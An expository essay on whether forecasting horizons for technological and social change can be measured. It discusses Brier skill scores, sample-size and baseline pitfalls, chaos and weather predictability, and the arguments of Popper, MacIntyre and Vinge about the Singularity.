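# Can Unpredictability Horizons for Technological and Social Change Be Tested?

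## What an unpredictability horizon is and how to measure one

An unpredictability horizon is a point in the future beyond which nobody can forecast a subject any better than a crude rule of thumb. The idea comes up mostly in arguments about technology and its effects on society. People who believe in such a horizon think we can usefully forecast a technology for the next few years, perhaps the next few decades, but that past some point detailed forecasts are no better than guesses. Their opponents think at least some things stay foreseeable for much longer. Both camps tend to argue from anecdote. Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that writers who think long-range forecasting works list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while writers who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly.

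World population is a favourable case for the optimists. In 1958, the United Nations report *The Future Growth of World Population* projected a population of 6.28 billion in 2000. *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review of population projections by the US National Academies, compared this with the UN's 1998 estimate of 6.06 billion for 2000. The projection, made 42 years ahead, was about 4% too high.

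That single forecast is weak evidence that the UN could foresee population four decades ahead. It is also a favorable example. Our World in Data, a statistics website, notes that population projections from the 1950s were often out by more than 10%. A 1980 forecast in the Open Philanthropy review put the population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which was further off although it was made only 20 years ahead. A much simpler method would have done about as well as the UN's. The world had roughly 2.9 billion people in 1958, and the total was growing by a little under 2% a year. Compounding at 1.8% for 42 years gives 6.1 billion, and at 1.9% it gives 6.4 billion. The UN's demographers may have had excellent reasons for their number, but the number alone doesn't show that those reasons improved on this arithmetic.

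So a test needs many forecasts, made at varying lengths of time ahead, and a simple baseline to compare them with. It also needs a clear statement of the claim, because two claims share the same name.

### A rolling horizon and a wall

In one version, a rolling horizon, the limit depends only on lead time, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. If the limit is twenty years, a forecaster in 1950 could forecast as far as 1970, and one in 2000 as far as 2020.

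In the other version, the limit is a wall at a particular event or date, and forecasts of what lies past it fail no matter how near or far away they are made. The best-known example is the writer Vernor Vinge's claim about the arrival of superhuman AI, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. In *Re: The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked a defender of that idea why there should be "a special time S" that makes forecasting harder, beyond the ordinary difficulty of looking further ahead.

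The two claims predict different patterns in a record of scored forecasts. With a rolling horizon of twenty years, accuracy falls with lead time in the same way whether the forecasts date from 1950 or 2000. With a wall at an arbitrary date such as 2040, the usable lead time shrinks as the date approaches, from thirty years in 2010 to ten in 2030 and one in 2039. A forecast made in 2010 about 2035 could do well at a lead time of twenty-five years, while one made in 2039 about 2041 would fail at a lead time of two.

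Old forecasts can therefore test a rolling horizon directly, since a twenty-year horizon would have limited forecasters in 1950 as much as it would today. They cannot directly test a wall that still lies ahead, because every forecast that anyone has scored came due before it.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

A forecast is a statement about the future that someone can later compare with what happened. Many old forecasts are too vague for that, which is a large problem in its own right. The easiest kind to grade gives a probability for a yes-or-no event, and the usual way to grade it goes back to a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between this outcome and the stated probability, square it, and average over all the forecasts. The result is the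 Brier score, and lower is better. A forecaster who gave 70% to something that happened adds 0.09 to the total; if it did not happen, 0.49. Perfect forecasts score 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Brier's original formula counts the gap for "yes" and the gap for "no" separately, so his scores are twice as large.)

A Brier score means little by itself, because some questions are easier than others. Anyone can score well on whether it will rain in the Sahara. What matters is the comparison with a baseline, a simple rival forecast such as the base rate (how often events of this kind happen), "no change", or a trend extended with a ruler. Skill expresses that comparison in one number:

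skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecasts ÷ Brier score of the baseline)

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1. Forecasts no better than the baseline have a skill of 0, and worse ones go negative.

If the event happens on 20% of a large set of questions, a forecaster who knows only this base rate and answers 20% every time scores 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. A forecaster who answers "no" with full confidence every time is right on four questions out of five but scores worse, at 0.20. Brier had noticed that a forecaster without any skill does best by always stating the base rate.

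Suppose forecasters who try harder score 0.08 on questions one year ahead, 0.144 at ten years and 0.16 at twenty. Dividing each score by the baseline's 0.16 and subtracting the result from 1 gives skill of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The table also shows one pattern of answers that would produce these scores, in which the forecasters give a higher probability to the 20% of questions they think most likely to come true than to the rest.

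| Lead time | Brier score | Skill | Answer on the likeliest fifth | Answer on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.08 | 0.5 | 77% | 6% |
| 10 years | 0.144 | 0.1 | 45% | 14% |
| 20 years | 0.16 | 0 | 20% | 20% |

If we plot skill against lead time, the measured horizon is the point where the curve reaches zero. Here that is twenty years or somewhat less, because the example has no scores for lead times between ten and twenty years.

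The last two columns show calibration and discrimination separately, while a Brier score combines them. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 45% of the events given a 45% probability should happen. Discrimination is the degree to which forecasters give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The forecasters in the table are perfectly calibrated at every lead time, but they lose discrimination as lead time grows. At twenty years they are still perfectly calibrated even though they know only the base rate, so good calibration at long range is not by itself evidence of foresight.

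Poor calibration can also hide foresight. If the ten-year forecasters became overconfident and said 100% instead of 45% and 0% instead of 14%, they would still sort the questions as well as before, but their Brier score would rise to 0.22 and their skill would fall to −0.37. A reader who looked only at skill would put the horizon at less than ten years, even though correcting for overconfidence would recover the information in the forecasts.

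Several sciences already measure horizons like this, under various names. *Living with the butterfly effect* (Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe, 2015), from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, defines a "forecast skill horizon" as the lead time at which forecasts stop being more accurate than the record of past weather for the season. It reports a horizon of 23 days for temperatures about a mile up in the northern hemisphere. The Bundesbank's *The trouble with predictions* (2018) describes tests by Jörg Breitung and Malte Knüppel of professional forecasts for the euro area and the G7 countries. Forecasts of economic growth were more accurate than the long-run average for about two quarters ahead, and forecasts of inflation for about three.

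### Why a horizon is easier to refute than to confirm

Anyone who asserts a horizon claims that no forecast, by any method, will beat the baseline past that point. A single method with reliable skill at a longer lead time would refute the claim. Failed forecasts cannot prove it, because they show only that the methods tried did not work, and a better method may be found later. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a paper on forecasting airborne dust, computes a horizon for each model it tests and warns that these horizons do not show what is predictable in theory.

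Weather forecasting has a long enough record to show a measured horizon moving. Buizza and colleagues report that around 2003 the European centre could forecast the North Atlantic Oscillation, a large pressure pattern that shapes European winters, to about day 9. Ten years later it could do so to about day 13. The earlier horizon was therefore at least four days or so short of any limit set by the atmosphere itself.

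The two-week limit on weather forecasts has not held up as a fixed boundary either, though the strongest evidence against it comes from forecasts whose starting conditions were adjusted in hindsight. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the limit to a 1966 study, in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days, and to an extrapolation of that rate. For 732 starting times in 2020, Vonich and Hakim searched for small changes to the recorded initial weather that would make forecasts from GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, match what later happened. Errors at ten days fell by 86% on average. In a subset of 61 cases, where they searched over a longer window, the forecasts kept some skill to 33 days.

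But they found those starting conditions by using the weather that came afterwards. This proves that suitable starting conditions exist, but they say nobody yet knows how to find them in real time. Some of the gain is also specific to GraphCast. When they fed the same starting conditions to a different model, the improvement peaked at 21%, four days out. The result counts against the idea that the atmosphere makes skillful forecasts impossible after two weeks, but it does not show that a forecaster could have achieved that skill in real time.

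The argument also depends on what "reliable" means. If a hundred worthless methods are put through a test that each has a one-in-twenty chance of passing by luck, about five will pass, and an enthusiast can publish those five. A fair refutation needs to test the winning method on questions that weren't in the first test.

*The ecological forecast limit revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024) treats the limit that a model reaches against real observations as a lower bound on the horizon. It gets an upper bound by having the model forecast its own simulated world, where the model is perfect by construction. This upper bound applies to real forests and fish stocks to the extent that the simulation resembles them. Nobody has a simulation of society good enough to make such a bound very credible, so scored forecasts of social and technological change supply only lower bounds and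 can't confirm a horizon. Repeated failure by many good methods still makes large undiscovered skill less likely, provided the tests were big enough to have found it.

### How many forecasts a test needs

Samples are often too small. If a researcher can find only 50 forecasts by the ten-year forecasters described earlier, whose true skill is 0.1, luck in which events come true will typically move their measured skill up or down by about 0.11, which is more than the whole effect. Measured skill will be zero or negative in about one such study in six, and will be positive and statistically significant at the usual level in only about one in six. A result of "no significant skill at ten years" from such a study is therefore almost no evidence about the horizon.

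It takes about 450 forecasts to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a skill of 0.1 here, and about 860 if the true skill is 0.05. These figures assume that the questions are independent, which they rarely are. Twenty energy forecasts made in 1970 could all fail together because of the 1973 oil crisis, and would then carry much less information than twenty separate tests. Using simulated forecasts of rare events, Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino (2008) similarly found in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* that it takes a few hundred forecasts to establish that any skill exists.

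The problem is worst near the horizon, because skill is smallest there. As skill declines, it becomes indistinguishable from noise before it reaches zero, so small studies tend to report horizons that are too short. The Bundesbank brief acknowledges that its own sample may have been too small to detect skill beyond the two or three quarters it reports.

### How the baseline and the question move the answer

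A baseline that is too weak has the opposite effect and makes forecasts with no skill appear to have some. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined a planet with two islands where weather forecasters can do no better than draw at random from each island's usual climate. They simulated 40,000 days of weather and forecasts. When they pooled the islands and used their average climate as the baseline, the standard scores showed skill, and this apparent skill grew as they set the two climates further apart.

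The same thing can happen with forecasts about technology. Suppose half the questions concern bold inventions, of which 5% arrive on time, and half concern modest improvements, of which 35% do. The pooled base rate is 20%, and the baseline scores 0.16 as before. A forecaster who answers 5% to every bold question and 35% to every modest one scores 0.1375, a skill of 0.14. That is higher than the skill of the ten-year forecasters in the table, and it requires no insight into any particular invention. Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group against its own base rate, which gives this forecaster a skill of zero.

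Whether the 0.14 is spurious depends on what someone who believes in a horizon means by it. If bold inventions keep arriving at 5% and modest ones at 35%, it is wrong to say that anything could happen after twenty years, because a stable base rate is knowledge about the future. Those rates are still consistent with the narrower claim that no one can tell which inventions will arrive. A horizon measured against a baseline never implies total ignorance beyond it. *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, a Bank of Canada paper, defines the "content horizon" of an economic forecast as the point past which it adds nothing to the long-run average, which forecasters can still use.

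The wording of the question matters just as much. The Bundesbank brief gives a horizon of three quarters for inflation and two for growth, but the inflation forecasts are for change over a whole year, part of which has already passed when the forecast is made. According to the brief, when these forecasts are converted to change over a single quarter, they are informative only for the current quarter.

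Coarser questions generally have longer horizons. In the European centre's figures for the southern hemisphere, the temperature horizon is 16.5 days for a forecast of a particular moment, 18 days for a two-day average and 25 days for an eight-day average, with the same atmosphere and forecasting system in each case. Population forecasts show a similar pattern. The National Academies found that errors can be larger for single countries, and for the very young and the very old, than for the world as a whole.

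If a question is too coarse, though, forecasters can't show any skill in answering it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Muehlhauser quotes, doubts that anyone can predict politics ten years out beyond the "excruciatingly obvious", such as that there will be conflicts. "There will be wars in the 2040s" is very probably true, but everybody would say so, which leaves forecasters almost no room to improve on the baseline. "These two countries will go to war in 2043" is too specific. If such a war breaks out in one case out of a thousand, a person who always answers 0.1% gets a Brier score of 0.001, which looks superb but requires no knowledge of where or when wars will happen. It would take an enormous number of such questions to show whether anyone does better. A useful test needs questions in between, such as whether more people will die in wars in one decade than in the decade before.

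## The case that some of the future cannot be foreseen in principle

Unlike failed forecasts, a sound argument from principle could establish a horizon, because it would cover every forecasting method, including those nobody has tried. Philosophers have argued that the growth of knowledge limits what can be foreseen, and work on the weather suggests that chaos does too.

### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

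The philosopher Karl Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against "historicism", his name for the belief that history follows laws or patterns from which we can work out its future course. Marx was a main target. In the preface Popper reduced his case to a short argument, and its core is this:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
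3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

From there he concluded that no theory of history can do for societies what physics does for planets, and that historicism collapses.

The premise that knowledge shapes history is hard to dispute. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus could not have accounted for farming advances that nobody had made yet.

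Popper found the premise about future knowledge convincing in itself, since "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He also believed he could prove it formally, by showing that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results in advance. To predict next year's conclusion, it would have to do next year's reasoning now, and then it would already have the result. Popper thought the same was true of a society of scientists.

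Popper's conclusion is narrower than it may seem. As McDonough notes, he immediately allowed for some social forecasts, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions. He also claimed only that history is unpredictable to the extent that new knowledge influences it, and that extent varies. In 1958, the UN projected the world population for 2000 and came close. It did so before regulators approved the contraceptive pill and before most of the Green Revolution in farming, both of which affected population. The UN may have been lucky, especially as the two influences pushed in opposite directions. But new knowledge can greatly affect history without making every large-scale forecast wrong.

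### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the argument a more vivid form in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a companion asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that nobody will invent the wheel because he has just invented it. Predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and MacIntyre thinks that saying what a wheel is amounts to inventing it.

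MacIntyre applies this argument only to radically new concepts. He adds three other reasons why human affairs are unpredictable: people cannot foresee choices they have yet to make, they try to outguess one another, and trivial accidents can have large effects. But he also thinks much of social life is predictable. People catch more colds in winter, for instance, and putting more qualified scientists on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely.

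### Foreseeing an invention without inventing it

That last concession points to the main weakness in the argument. Knowing that people will learn something is different from knowing what they will learn. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to finish in fifteen years, and the project announced completion in 2003. The planners had predicted a large addition to human knowledge without knowing the sequence itself. People can estimate when knowledge will arrive, even though it is trivially true that nobody can know today what people will first learn tomorrow.

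Describing an invention is also usually much easier than making it. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites in geostationary orbit in 1945, and the first one reached that orbit in 1964. The wheel suits MacIntyre's argument because the idea is so much of the invention. A forecaster can often skip the description and predict only a capability ("a machine that carries people through the air") or a cost. For example, people extend the falling price trend of solar panels without knowing which improvements will keep it going.

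Such forecasts can be wrong without being incoherent. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled manner within two decades, and fusion power stations still don't exist. This was a reasonable thing to estimate, and Bhabha was too optimistic. His error is evidence about how accurate forecasts are, but it doesn't show that such forecasts are logically impossible.

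Popper and MacIntyre are still right about several things, including that some questions depend on concepts nobody has yet. In 1890, before the discovery of radioactivity, no one could have put a probability on nuclear reactors supplying a tenth of the world's electricity. But people could have put a probability on some new source of energy rivaling coal, so the limit applies much more to specific questions than to broad ones.

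An invention's consequences can also depend on how it works. H. G. Wells foresaw atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, but he imagined that a man could carry enough explosive in a handbag to wreck half a city. Real bombs needed fuel that only governments could afford to produce, which has strongly influenced who owns them. Someone who foresees what an invention will do, but not how it will work, may therefore misjudge its effects on society.

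A forecast can also change the events it predicts. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx and adjust their practices to prevent the revolution. This is a problem for famous forecasts but not for ones that nobody reads, and publicity can just as well help a forecast come true.

These arguments do not establish how long the horizon is. If the growth of knowledge makes history unpredictable, it does so for next week as well as for the next century, and only the amount of disruption differs. Anyone who claims that foresight is impossible beyond twenty years needs to know how quickly new ideas disrupt the thing being forecast.

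### How errors grow in a chaotic system

The argument from chaos does involve a rate. In a chaotic system, two states that are almost the same become very different, even though both obey the same laws. Since nobody can measure the present exactly, the forecaster cannot tell which of many nearly identical states is the real one, and a small initial error keeps doubling until the forecast is no better than a random guess:

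time until the forecast is useless = doubling time × log₂(error at which it is useless ÷ starting error)

Suppose the error doubles every three days and the forecast is useless once the error has grown sixteenfold. That takes four doublings, or 12 days. Halving the starting error adds three days before the error reaches that same size, and halving it again adds another three. So far there is no absolute limit, but each gain is harder to achieve, and an extra month would need measurements about a thousand times as accurate.

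In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that fluids such as the atmosphere can be predicted only for a limited time, however small the initial errors. In these fluids, large patterns contain smaller ones, as weather systems contain clouds. Errors in the smaller patterns double much faster, then spread to the larger ones. In his simple model, a forecaster could predict cumulus clouds about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

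Suppose that each halving of the starting error requires observing finer and faster features, and so adds only half as much time as the one before. If the first halving adds 1.5 days to the 12-day forecast, the next adds 0.75, then 0.375, and so on. The total approaches 15 days but never passes it, however good the measurements become.

This is stronger than the chaos in Lorenz's better-known 1963 model, which has no interacting scales, as *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Physics Today, 2024) explains. In *Predictability* (1972), the talk that made the butterfly famous, Lorenz estimated that errors double in about three days in the coarse features of the weather and in hours or less in the fine ones. The fixed limit depends on errors spreading from the fine features to the coarse ones, which he admitted was "less firmly established" than the rest.

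### Measuring the two-week limit

Meteorologists cannot rerun the real atmosphere, so they ran models of it from slightly different starting points. Estimates of how long a small difference between runs takes to double began at four days, in a 1965 model with 28 variables, then rose to five days in 1966 and fell to three in 1969.

Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, used existing forecasts to measure how quickly small differences in starting conditions grow. Every day, the European weather centre forecast the weather for each of the next ten days. Yesterday's forecast for today and today's observed weather are two slightly different starting points, and the centre had already run its model forward from both. Lorenz compared such pairs over 100 days in the winter of 1980–81, using the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars,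 a standard summary of the weather a few miles up. The smallest average difference between forecasts, 25 meters, took about 3.5 days to double. Larger differences grew more slowly and leveled off at about 110 meters, where the two forecasts were little more alike than forecasts picked at random.

He fitted these differences with a simple equation:

dE/dt = aE − bE²

Here E is the error. The first term makes small errors grow exponentially, and the second slows their growth as they approach the ceiling. The best fit gave a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small errors. With this fit, an error that starts at 25 meters takes about 14 days to reach 95% of its ceiling, and one that starts half as large takes about 17 days.

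Lorenz used the same data to estimate how well the weather could be forecast. The skill of the centre's actual forecasts gave a lower bound. The rate at which the model's own forecasts diverged from each other gave an upper bound, if the model resembled the atmosphere well enough. He concluded that ten-day forecasts as good as the existing seven-day ones appeared possible.

Two weeks is therefore a rough estimate for day-to-day weather patterns. It doesn't contradict the European centre's 23-day horizon for temperature, since that horizon counts even slight improvements on the seasonal record.

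### Machine learning and the limit

Lorenz also said in 1972 that the limit would be refuted if someone validly demonstrated that some method generally gives good forecasts two weeks or more ahead. Vonich and Hakim only partly demonstrated this, because they had adjusted the starting conditions of their GraphCast forecasts in hindsight. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard of practical skill, a correlation of 0.6 between predicted and actual departures from normal weather. Vonich and Hakim suggested that errors in small features may only weakly affect large ones, which is the link Lorenz had been least sure of. Durran and Gingrich (2014) had provided some earlier support for this, arguing that large-scale errors may often be what limits forecasts of medium-sized weather features.

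Vonich and Hakim's later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), makes their 30-day result look weaker. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the weather that followed, separately for each of 36 dates. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% when they adjusted only the starting conditions. If adjusting the model works about as well as adjusting the starting conditions, then a close fit doesn't show that the original weather data were at fault, or that better data would have made the forecast possible.

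Vonich and Hakim also tried accepting a change to the starting conditions only if it improved forecasts from a second model, Pangu-Weather. The changes that passed cut GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% without the test. Some of the earlier gain may have come from overfitting, meaning the method fitted each known outcome without finding anything true about the atmosphere. They write that this possibility "raises uncertainty" about whether their earlier result is evidence of a longer limit.

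AI weather models may not be suitable for measuring the limit at all. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, compared versions of Pangu-Weather that step forward by different amounts of time. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacked the explosive growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described. The version with one-hour steps came much closer to reproducing that growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days. They argue that AI models do well because their training data leave out small, fast features, so the models learn the average effect of those features without inheriting their errors. This helps with forecasting, but they call it a "bug" when the aim is to represent the limits of predictability. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) similarly reports that four recent AI models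 poorly capture the rapid early growth of very small errors.

I don't think this refutes the 30-day result, because Vonich and Hakim checked their forecasts against real weather rather than another run of the model. Overfitting is the more serious worry.

### Whether societies have a doubling time

Chaos alone doesn't imply a short horizon. The solar system is chaotic, but errors in the planets' positions take millions of years to double, so astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead. To use chaos to estimate a horizon for society, someone would have to measure how fast errors in social forecasts grow.

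Researchers have no accepted figure for how far ahead technological and social change can be predicted. Economists have looked for chaos in price and output data since the 1980s without agreeing that they have found it. Lorenz's method of comparing successive weather forecasts is hard to apply to society, because he compared two runs of the same equations. When a panel of experts revises a forecast, the change reflects news and shifts of opinion as well as any instability in society.

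Experiments can show that social outcomes diverge. In 2006 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues let about 14,000 people listen to 48 unknown songs on a website and download the ones they liked. They split some of the visitors among eight separate groups and showed each visitor how often others in the same group had downloaded each song. One song came first in one group and fortieth in another. This is good evidence that small early differences can decide which song becomes a hit, but it doesn't show how long such differences take to double in a market, let alone in a country. Those who apply the butterfly effect to politics, such as Tetlock, borrow the mechanism from weather without a measured rate at which political differences grow.

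Even strong chaos would leave some things foreseeable, including averages, as with the European centre's temperatures. Lorenz (1975) also distinguished forecasts of how the climate will vary from forecasts of how it would respond to a change, such as a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. Popper allowed similar social forecasts, about what follows from a stated condition.

### What the arguments predict about forecasting records

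Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments suggest that forecasters will do worst on questions that depend on new ideas, though they don't predict any particular decline in skill with lead time. To test this, researchers could ask judges who don't know the outcomes to rate how far each old question depended on ideas nobody had at the time, then compare skill across the ratings. The judges have to finish rating before anyone compares skill, because otherwise a defender of the argument can dismiss any successful forecast by saying that the invention wasn't radically new.

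Scored forecasts will also understate the problem, because they cover only the questions somebody thought to ask. Forecasters in 1890 made no predictions about nuclear reactors, for example, so scoring their forecasts would miss that omission. To check for such omissions, one could list the developments that mattered most between 1950 and 2000 and count how many of them anyone had described in 1950.

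Under chaos, small forecast errors should multiply at a steady rate and then level off, at about the same lead time whatever year the forecasts begin. The horizon therefore rolls forward with the starting year, and nothing in the argument suggests a horizon fixed at a particular date. Averages should stay predictable for longer than details. If forecasts of some social quantity reliably beat a good baseline fifty years ahead, then any chaos in that quantity is either slow or confined to its details.

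The distinctive prediction of Lorenz's 1969 argument is that better information eventually stops improving forecasts. A decline in accuracy as forecasts reach further ahead is much weaker evidence of chaos, because poor methods and unexpected inventions would produce the same decline. Testing Lorenz's prediction for society would take decades of comparable forecasts, made with steadily improving data.

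## The case for a wall at superhuman intelligence, and for a gradual fade

Popper's argument and the argument from chaos give no reason for foresight to fail at one date rather than another. Vernor Vinge, a mathematics professor and science fiction writer, thought foresight would fail when people created greater-than-human intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that this would probably happen between 2005 and 2030. He called the event the Singularity and described it as "a point where our models must be discarded".

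### What Vinge claimed

Vinge used the phrase "an opaque wall across the future" to describe what science-fiction writers faced. They could once set unimaginable beings millions of years away, he wrote, but their most careful extrapolations now led to something unknowable, and "soon". He had met the problem in his own work. Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* quotes his earlier remark that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war before then, "so that the world remains intelligible".

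Novelists' difficulties are weak evidence for a wall, because a novelist needs characters whom readers can follow and a forecaster doesn't. Someone might forecast a civilization's energy use quite well even if a novel about its inner life would be unreadable.

Vinge also gave two reasons that do bear on forecasting, and one is speed. People can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than animals can adapt through natural selection. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would speed up progress again, including progress in designing better machines. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within a century.

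The other reason is that superhuman minds might be very unlike ours. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", which is a human-like mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", which is a different kind of mind. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever produce a human insight. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts at very high bandwidth and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

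That would be a serious problem for forecasters, because ordinary social forecasts depend on minds being separate and lasting. To forecast the number of voters in 2100, we need to know what counts as one voter. If minds can merge and split again within a day, that question may have no clear answer.

Vinge's 1993 paper compares humans with rabbits, robins and chimpanzees, but people associate his argument with goldfish, a comparison he made elsewhere. In a 2008 interview published in Orban (2024), *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. If superhuman minds surpass us as much as we surpass goldfish, and they run the world, we cannot foresee what happens in it. Vinge drew that conclusion in a *Wired* interview, telling Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, that "things are completely unknowable beyond that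 point".

### From "unknowable" to "less understandable"

In 1998 Robin Hanson organized a debate about this claim. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge answered each of them, and then anyone could join a two-week discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change.

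Vinge's answers were milder than his interviews. He now wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against critics who thought people could understand superhuman minds in a general way. His intuition still favored the strong version, but he had come to find a more level-headed picture plausible too. In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human one, but it would draw on extraordinarily good intuition. Such a being would be more creative than any person, but people could still imagine it.

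Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, described what comes after the event as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", but he used stronger wording elsewhere. He told the interviewer Blaschke that it was "intrinsically unknowable" to people on our side of the event, and in 2008 he said he was probably surer than most people that nobody could see past it.

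The two wordings imply different things about forecasting. If the world after superhuman AI is unknowable, forecasts about it have no skill. If it's only less understandable, forecasts lose some skill, but Vinge never said how much, so even a drop too small to measure would be consistent with the milder claim.

During the debate, some people suggested that "horizon" was a better word than "singularity". Vinge (1998) disagreed for two reasons in *Singularity*, a message to the list on September 19. First, "horizon" sounded to him like past technological changes, which the flexible human mind had been able to absorb. He expected this one to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. Second, the word suggests that the same person comes out on the other side of the change. Vinge compared the change to an embryo growing into a child. The child may include everything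 the embryo was, but it would be odd to say the embryo had moved on to a new place.

In the same message he agreed that someone who *became* greater than human would properly see a horizon. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made the same point to him in 1982, saying he intended to "ride that curve" and everything would be quite clear to him on the way.

This was a large concession, because it makes the wall depend on who is forecasting. People who grow smarter along with their machines may never reach it, but that doesn't help people trying to forecast 2060 with today's brains, for whom the claim was meant. Alexander Chislenko, an AI researcher who took part in the debate, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer and has no fixed position. He thought most people had already reached theirs, since they could no longer follow the systems transforming their society. Any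 test of the wall therefore has to specify whose forecasts it is about.

### What "unknowable" would have to mean

Hanson rejected the comparison with goldfish. He thought goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, not because we are many steps above them on a single ladder of intelligence. People have general language and increasingly good sciences of the mind, so in his view they should be able to understand a wide range of minds, including more capable ones. Groups also understand things that no single member does. Hanson saw no sharp horizon ahead and thought our view "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

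This is a good answer to the claim that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible in principle, but it does less to show that we can forecast what they will do. Most mathematicians can follow many proofs they would never have found themselves. Similarly, people might understand a superhuman invention once someone explained it, even if they could never have foreseen it.

On the other hand, a forecaster often doesn't need the details. A chess beginner playing a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves, but can predict who will win. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, made a similar point about insects. A butterfly has no idea what people are thinking, but it treats them as large animals to avoid, and that crude model often works. Finney concluded that people might correctly predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding them.

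The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that Vinge had combined three separate claims, namely that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will arrive, and that nobody can predict what follows. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, later counted nine meanings of "singularity", including "prediction horizon", and credited Bostrom with noticing the three main groups. Evidence for one of the three claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another. For example, very fast progress toward superintelligence wouldn't show that its results are unforeseeable.

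Bostrom called unpredictability "a very strong claim", since it means that we not only don't know what the world will be like after superintelligence but can't know. If that were true, he argued, we would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, because we couldn't anticipate the effects of our actions. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many capable people. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, has likewise warned that people treat events a few decades away as unknowable and become hasty as a result.

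These would be bad consequences of believing in a wall, but they don't show that there isn't one. Bostrom's argument does more to show that Vinge was inconsistent. Vinge wrote in 1998 that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" than a fast one, which is a forecast about what happens beyond the wall. He also attached a short 1996 essay to his replies. It describes superhuman minds competing as bacteria do, swapping useful material so that the losers' knowledge survives. He joked that this was one "possible flavor of unknowability".

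Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he thought economic reasoning would predict part of their behavior. And if its makers gave a superintelligence the values they intended, the world would tend toward whatever state those values favored, so one could forecast the outcome by asking what the makers wanted. Bostrom acknowledged that a mistake could give it other values, and that even if we knew its values, it could be hard to work out what a universe arranged to satisfy them would look like. Nobody will be able to score most of these forecasts soon, but they show that one can reason about what happens after superintelligence arrives.

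Michael Nielsen, a physicist working on quantum computing, argued that the future is predictable if we do not give every possible outcome the same probability. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would win, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. The future after superhuman AI would be unpredictable in this sense only if we could not consider any outcome more likely than another, which Nielsen thought was ridiculous. Superhuman machines would still be bound by physics, so they very probably couldn't send signals faster than light. They would also face computing problems that are provably impossible to solve efficiently, even on a quantum computer.

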